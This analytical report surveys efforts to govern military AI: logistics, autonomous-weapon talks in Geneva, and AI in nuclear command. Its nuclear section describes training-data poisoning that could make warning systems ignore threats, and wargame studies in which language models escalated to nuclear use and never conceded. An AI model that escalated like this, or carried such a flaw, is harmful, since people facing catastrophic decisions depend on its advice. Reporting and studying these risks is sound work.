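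Rivals have cooperated on rescue. In August 2005 a British underwater robot freed a Russian mini-submarine trapped off Kamchatka, saving its seven crew. Russia later sent a submarine to a NATO rescue exercise. Neither case involved modern AI, but navies could share software that predicts where survivors will drift without revealing much about their own forces. Such goodwill is unreliable, though. In November 2007 China refused to let American minesweepers in distress enter Hong Kong.

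Mine clearance after a war looks similarly promising, since neither side gains when an old mine kills a farmer. The UN already publishes mine clearance standards that any country can use. Armies could add photographs of old mines and an agreed way to measure how many mines a detection program misses. They would be more reluctant to share the best detection programs, because these can also help an attacking army cross a minefield.

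Much medical software needs no military agreement. A program that reads X-rays works the same way in a field hospital as in a civilian one, and the medical regulators of the United States, China and Russia already belong to the same forum. Software that plans the evacuation of the wounded is more sensitive, because its records reveal a country's losses. In Ukraine, the Delta command system coordinates both evacuations and artillery strikes, so no outsider could inspect the medical part without coming close to the part used for strikes.

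General test methods may spread between rivals without their armed forces negotiating. China has made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard, and NATO now wants to adopt civilian standards unchanged, so suppliers to both sides could end up managing their AI under the same standard. The benefit would be limited, because neither side would learn how well the other's systems work.

### Can logistics be called low-stakes?

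Armies can lose wars because they run out of fuel or ammunition. Russian columns advancing on Kyiv in 2022 stalled partly because they ran short of supplies. Logistics software is called "low-impact" because its failures do little harm, but it can still give an army a large advantage.

The objection would be decisive against a limit on AI in logistics. No major power has an obvious reason to accept one, and inspectors could hardly tell an army's supply software from a retailer's. The objection is much weaker against a common data format or test method, which leaves each army free to build the best software it can. So agreement on low-impact uses is easy mainly because the proposed rules are standards, which take no capability away. This only modestly supports the idea that states agree more readily when little military advantage is at stake.

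### Whether easy agreements lead to hard ones

The Cold War offers some encouragement for starting with low-impact uses. The superpowers joined agreements on Antarctica (1959), space (1967) and the seabed (1971) before they signed SALT I in 1972, which limited weapons that both valued highly. The Antarctic treaty even let each inspect the other's stations. But the order of events does not show that one agreement caused the next. SALT I also relied on satellites for verification, which experience in Antarctica could not have supplied.

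Military contacts between the United States and China are a more discouraging case. In the 1980s Washington sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radars, and agreed to modernise its F-8 fighters. It suspended the contacts and arms sales after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and China cancelled the fighter programme the next year. Contacts resumed in 1993, but China repeatedly broke them off, including after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The contacts also did not lead to talks on more dangerous weapons. The two presidents agreed in 2006 to discuss nuclear arms, but a year later a Pentagon official told Congress that China's military had not responded. China did agree in 2007 to a military hotline, which the United States had long sought.

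A government can easily show displeasure by suspending exchanges like these, because it gives up so little. Kan also found that contacts after 1993 never became as close as in the 1980s, when both countries were working against the Soviet Union. That suggests the political relationship shaped the military cooperation more than the cooperation improved the relationship.

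## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

AI that finds and attacks targets is much harder to limit than AI that orders spare parts, because it directly helps an army win battles. A small drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot, so an enemy who jams the link can usually stop the attack. A drone that can recognise a tank and follow it can finish the attack without the link. One soldier can also launch several such drones at once. An army that gave up these drones while its enemy kept them could lose ground quickly.

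A government that uses autonomous weapons bears little of the harm when they fail. If a drone mistakes a delivery van for a military truck, the victims are usually civilians on the other side of the front. Shared harm makes restraint easier, but the deaths of foreign civilians lead a government to restrain itself only if it cares about them or fears the consequences. Armies do worry about weapons that attack their own troops, but they can test for that without a treaty.

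Many states also build such weapons, so two or three powers could not settle the matter alone. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems from nine countries, including Iran, Turkey and Estonia. Armed forces had deployed 15 of them by 2024. Some are listed because they are uncrewed, though no one has shown that they choose targets. The components are often cheap. Campaigners warn in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that low costs could let these weapons multiply quickly, and the UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get them.

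### AI targeting in Gaza

The best-documented use of AI targeting was in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. The officers said they often spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

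The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders have not been able to test either account. Even by the officers' account, the software did not cause all the harm, because commanders chose to accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

Less is known about the accuracy of American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. That figure, like the Pentagon's total for the war, measures speed and does not show how many targets were the right ones.

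In both wars, officers formally approved the strikes. A ban on autonomous weapons might therefore leave the most heavily used AI targeting systems untouched.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This is also true of some older weapons, and critics say the American definition of autonomous weapons is so broad that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

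China proposed a far narrower definition in 2018. It covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to do more than people expected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds like this learning requirement exclude most weapons that exist or soon will. A state could support a ban based on China's definition without giving up anything it plans to build.

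A single weapon can also switch categories, since some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) can either wait for a person's approval or strike alone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore classify systems by what the AI does. They propose stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves the result. That would include Maven and Lavender but leave out the Harpy, whose simple radar-seeking behaviour is predictable. It would also require armies to open the tools they now value most to oversight, so governments would probably resist it more than a narrower rule.

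### The arguments over new law

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions before attacking. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by war. India warned the same meeting against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a machine transcript of the meeting.

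Part of the military case for autonomous weapons is speed. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and navies have used guns with an automatic mode for this since the 1980s. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the ship might sink. Armies also fear that they would obey a ban while their enemies secretly broke it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed rules meant to avoid the first problem. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be restricted but not banned, so a ship's gun that fires only at missiles could remain legal.

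The ICRC's main argument is that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict. A soldier who fires a bullet knows roughly where it will go, but an autonomous weapon can strike anything that matches its target profile, as the ICRC argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Before attacking, a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, which is hard to do without knowing what the weapon will strike, when or where.

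Supporters of new rules also worry about accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, told Reuters that existing law puts duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and that some states see a gap there. Commanders remain responsible for the weapons they launch, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds, but a court would struggle to convict someone for an error that nobody foresaw. Austria said at the September meeting that, without common rules, each country could interpret the law in its own way.

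The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. Few commanders want a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict, though they may disagree about which weapons those are. Many would like drones that can hunt enemy soldiers, who are among the main targets of the drone war in Ukraine. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore be easier for armies to accept, but it would also change less.

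### The Geneva talks from 2013 to September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols limit particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met on the subject in 2014. A group of government experts took over in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, none of which banned anything. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate binding rules.

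Many governments came to favour a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others, for example by limiting where, when and against what an army may use them. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

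Its draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The words "context appropriate" allow the amount of control to vary. An operator at sea might let a gun fire at incoming missiles automatically, while one in a city might have to check every target. States could also disagree about how much control a particular case requires.

At the March 2026 session, American diplomats objected to the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The Pentagon had already used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launching a weapon, whereas control suggests that someone can still steer or stop it after launch. Many delegations thought the American wording too weak to protect civilians.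 Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard would work, not whether its wording already appears in the law.

A few weeks before the session, a dispute between the Pentagon and its suppliers showed how the wording could affect military AI contracts. Anthropic barred customers from using its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the company refused to change its terms, the US government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI then signed a contract with the Pentagon that reportedly bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A treaty requiring human control would make that clause stricter. Without one, the limit depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy.

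The expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Before that, the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, found that the text had also lost its references to the weapons' design and development, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The United States had accepted reliability, explainability and traceability in NATO's 2021 principles for military AI. It may be easier to promise such things to allies than to rivals, though the US government had also changed since 2021.

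The text still recognises that armies need human control and judgement to comply with the laws of war. But Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", which could include setting a drone's search area before it takes off. The text also restricts weapons that armies cannot use in line with humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the United States and Russia gave up little. Even so, the group had agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons, and the American delegate praised it as an advance that the talks had long failed to achieve.

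### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

Russia led the opposition. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. Some of Russia's opposition had little to do with AI, because it also wanted to prevent the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

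The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. But the two governments agreed on the main point, which was to avoid committing to binding rules.

China's position was less clear. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity. At the September meeting, it had asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This position lets China appear more willing than the United States to accept a binding instrument, while Washington and Moscow block one.

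European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a treaty, while Britain resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The Guardian counted France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law, although France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Its position counts against the idea that states resist limits on weapons they need, though a government can safely support a treaty that it expects Russia to block.

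The table uses Magnus Løvold's account of how the proposed mandate changed during the week, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
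| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Negotiators announced the final deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

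The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and, according to Anews, will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But either Russia or the United States can block both the recommendation in 2028 and any protocol that might follow.

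### One veto against 163 votes

The CCW parties decide by consensus, so a text fails if a single state objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how hard unanimity is to reach even when each state is very likely to agree.

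Consensus also gives the strongest bargaining position to the state that cares least about reaching a deal. The countries that wanted rules feared leaving Geneva with nothing, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, so they preferred a weak mandate to none. Russia was content with no mandate, so each time it refused, the others had a reason to offer another concession.

Three weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, had voted on the same question. On 29 October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

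Support has hardly changed since the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. It fell to 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and then recovered. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2026 one. The American armed forces already valued autonomous weapons in 2023, so the change of government explains the switch better than military advantage does.

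The 163 votes also overstate the support for a binding treaty. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules in Geneva, yet none of the four voted against the resolution. A government takes on no obligation by voting for a resolution in New York, but it has to be more careful in Geneva, where the result might one day bind its army.

### A treaty outside the convention

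States that cannot get a treaty in Geneva can negotiate one elsewhere. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might do so, and Løvold thinks they now have no other choice.

The landmine ban is the usual precedent. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited every government willing to accept a complete ban to come back and sign one the following year. More than 120 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

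The ban still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and the United States largely stopped using them without signing. But the treaty did not bind Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers can hold for decades while its members feel safe, but a threatened member may come to believe that it restricts them and not their enemy.

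A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness from the start, because none of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva is among the nine weapon-producing countries listed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Supporters can reply that the treaty would stigmatise the weapons and so put pressure on countries outside it. That pressure would probably be weaker than it was with landmines, because anyone can recognise a mine and the injuries it causes, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone chose its own target.

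Even some countries that want binding rules prefer to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa called for a clear mandate to negotiate, but warned that spreading the talks across several forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also opposed parallel efforts, and Russia called them counterproductive. Russia has its own interest in keeping the talks in Geneva, since it would have no veto elsewhere.

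The General Assembly offers a route between the two. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the international arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia never joined and the United States never ratified it, but China joined in 2020. A similar vote on autonomous weapons would let states keep the text they have already drafted with the major powers and allow those powers to join later, though it could not force them to.

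### Pledges outside the UN

Governments have also made promises about military AI outside any treaty. The American-led political declaration of 2023 covers all military uses of AI, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Its supporters promise, for example, to test their systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A careful army would do most of these things anyway, which made the promises easy to accept and limits how much they can change what armies do.

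The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The A Coruña meeting was the third.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
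| A Coruña, February 2026 | List of 20 principles | 35 | Declined | Declined |

The texts became more concrete as support fell, which fits the idea that governments sign vague promises because such promises require little of them. But three summits are too few to prove this, and the change of US government between the second and third may also have affected support.

An American vote at the end of 2025 suggests that politics mattered as well. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI whose practical step was to hold informal exchanges of views in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, it passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. No country would have lost a weapon or revealed a secret by taking part, so military advantage does not explain the American vote. A more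 likely reason is the administration's hostility to UN governance of AI in general.

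## Nuclear command and control

American and Russian diplomats spent years in Geneva resisting binding rules on human control of autonomous weapons, but both governments have said, in some form, that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, and most nuclear powers would gain little by letting a machine start one. But a leader deciding whether to launch depends on a long chain of sensors, analysts and software. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human authority over launch will mean little unless agreements turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

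### From sensor to launch order

The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track missiles in flight. AI might recognise a launch sooner than a person could. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. An enemy could also tamper with the AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that poisoned training data could teach a system to ignore particular threats, and that the flaw might go unnoticed until a crisis.

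In September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Oko used no machine learning, but an army that trusted a newer system completely might have no officer checking its warnings, or might have one who believed a false warning.

Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. They are a one-in-a-million chance of an attack on a given day, and a sensor that catches 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

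| What reports an attack | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two sensors whose errors are unrelated | 99% |
| Two sensors, if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second | 9% |

The last two rows matter for data fusion, the next step in the chain, which combines readings from several sensors with intelligence reports. A second sensor is valuable because it is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because they were running a training exercise. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. If one AI model interpreted the data from every sensor, a single flaw in the model could make all the sensors appear to agree, and officers might feel almost certain of an attack that was probably not happening.

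Military planners then prepare options for the leader, who may have only minutes to choose. A language model could draft the options or rank them. It might leave out a good one, such as waiting for more information, and the leader would not know it was missing. Earlier mistakes would also carry through to the options. If the warning software wrongly reported 50 missiles, the planning software would propose reasonable responses to 50 missiles, and an officer who checked those responses would find nothing wrong with them.

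People often trust automated advice too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American crews fired on friendly aircraft because they wrongly trusted the Patriot air defence system to tell friend from foe.

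The last link carries the order to the crews who launch the weapons. In the American system, a person must activate the order, and machines then deliver it to commanders in the field. AI could route messages around damaged equipment or detect intruders, but an error could block a genuine order and prevent retaliation, or let through a false one that might lead crews to launch without authority. A lack of response can also be dangerous. According to most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack, and pass launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. A false detection combined with a communications failure might therefore make it appear that the leadership had been killed. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

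### Why states can afford to promise human control over launch

A country has a secure second strike if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Its leaders can then wait to learn whether a warning is real. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, which an automatic system would do.

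A simple calculation shows how much depends on this confidence. Automating the launch decision is worthwhile for a state only if:

gV > aH

- g is how much automation raises the chance that the state can retaliate after an attack.
- V is what certain retaliation would be worth to the state each year, mainly because it deters attacks.
- a is the yearly chance that automation causes an accidental launch.
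- H is the harm that such a launch would do to the state.

Suppose H is ten times V. If automation raises a secure state's chance of retaliating from 95% to 98%, the state should automate only if the risk of an accident is below 0.3% a year. If automation raises a vulnerable state's chance from 30% to 80%, that state could accept a risk of up to 5% a year, about 17 times as high. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two governments that fear nuclear war equally might make different choices.

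A secure state also does better to keep people in charge of launch even if a rival automates, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rival's system makes an accident more likely but does not threaten the state's submarines. A promise to keep people in charge of launch therefore needs little verification and no threat of retaliation for breaking it. The promise may also change little, because such a state would probably have kept people in charge anyway.

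The argument fails for a state that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation for this reason. Leaders who expect an attack to destroy their missiles have a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, and AI could deliver the warning faster. If they expect to die in the attack, they have a reason to let local commanders, or a machine, launch without them. Pakistan has promised human control, but North Korea and Israel have not.

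Russia has a large arsenal but considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz thinks this could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. The United States kept a crew in its plans for the B-21 bomber, partly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Uncrewed submarines might make a small nuclear power more secure because they could stay hidden at sea longer, but nobody on board could question a mistaken order.

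Dictators may have another reason to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers and a machine cannot join a coup. Automation could also make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may take a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. As in the game of Chicken, the side that commits first may gain an advantage, which could appeal even to a state with a secure second strike.

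AI that finds submarines or mobile launchers could undermine a state's confidence in its second strike, but Horowitz doubts that it will do so soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit each before it moved, and underwater drones searching for submarines have little power and struggle to communicate. But a government may lose confidence before the technology works, and that fear could lead it to automate. There is still too little evidence of how armed forces are putting AI into nuclear systems to test Horowitz's argument properly.

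### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces already use language models for planning and analysis, so researchers have tested what these models do in a nuclear crisis. In the best-known study, Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a regime's fight for survival.

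On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

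At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

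The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions available, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

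Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far more restraint. They asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

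Payne's models had many chances to use nuclear weapons, which explains part of the difference. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models, the scenarios and how each side reacted to the other.

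The models' inconsistency may matter more for military advice than their average aggressiveness. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the researchers had no way to judge which answers were right.

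Neither study can show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Payne's games had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning to a player that the opportunity might not come again, which may have encouraged aggression. Jensen and colleagues did not let models consult allies, signal privately or ask for more information. Neither team had people play the same scenarios for comparison, or tested whether a real leader would follow the advice. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies.

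*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne also ran the games only in English. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. It is hard to rely on a model for advice on nuclear war if its recommendations depend on the language it reasons in.

### What governments have promised

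In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This is one of the broadest such promises, and France and Britain have made a similar one.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), contains this wording and urges other states to make similar declarations.

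On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*), and it was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

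Mennesson and Harjani describe the objections to the resolution. The United States, Britain and France said it left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan thought it covered too few of the risks and did not account for differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

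These votes are some evidence against the idea that states agree most easily where failure would be catastrophic and little advantage is at stake. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it was not legally binding and they had already promised much of what it asked. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their behaviour. These states may accept human control as their own policy but refuse to let other countries define it. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

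The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They have their own forum, which would suit Russia. Arms Control Today reported on 1 November 2026 that nuclear-weapon states were consulting, but the five have announced no joint commitment on AI.

Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

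On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about the use of AI in early warning, command and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### What the promises cover

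| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where "critical to informing" the president | National policy |
| France and Britain | Yes | Yes, in similar words | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | Public declaration |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Partly, as it does not name early warning | Non-binding resolution without a nuclear-armed supporter |
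| Trump and Xi, 2026 | By implication | Unclear | Bessent's description, with no written text |

Bessent first described the 2026 understanding as being that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, which could cover warning and advice. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would include a nuclear strike, but it leaves open what counts as major, and he did not mention nuclear weapons.

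None of these commitments defines a minimum human role. Suppose AI reports an attack, combines the evidence, recommends a strike and leaves the president four minutes to decide. If the president approves the strike without being able to question any of it, that would arguably satisfy both US understandings with China. The 2022 US policy would also require a person in the earlier steps, but that person might only pass on the software's output.

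Outsiders also cannot inspect compliance. To confirm that people control each step, inspectors would have to learn how a country detects attacks and sends its orders, and a rival could use that knowledge to blind the sensors or cut off the leadership. The lack of inspection matters less for the launch decision, where a secure state has little reason to cheat, than for early warning, where a state may believe that faster software gives it an advantage.

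### Making human control work

The simplest proposal, in Resolution 80/23, is for each nuclear-armed state to publish its own rules. Outsiders could not check whether a state followed its rules, but its legislators and officers could at least hold the government to them. Pakistan's objection would still apply, because a state that relies on secrecy to protect a small arsenal has more to lose by explaining its procedures.

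Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, wants governments to specify which decisions humans must make. Without clear limits, he told VOA, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks researchers have worked out too few concrete examples of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Such examples would make it easier to list the decisions reserved for humans, although governments might still disagree about what counts as making a decision.

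Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning. States could promise, for instance, that a person will compare readings from two kinds of sensor, interpreted by separate software, before a warning reaches the leader. This would guard against the shared errors that data fusion can create. But the check would take time, and a state that plans to launch before incoming warheads destroy its missiles has the least time.

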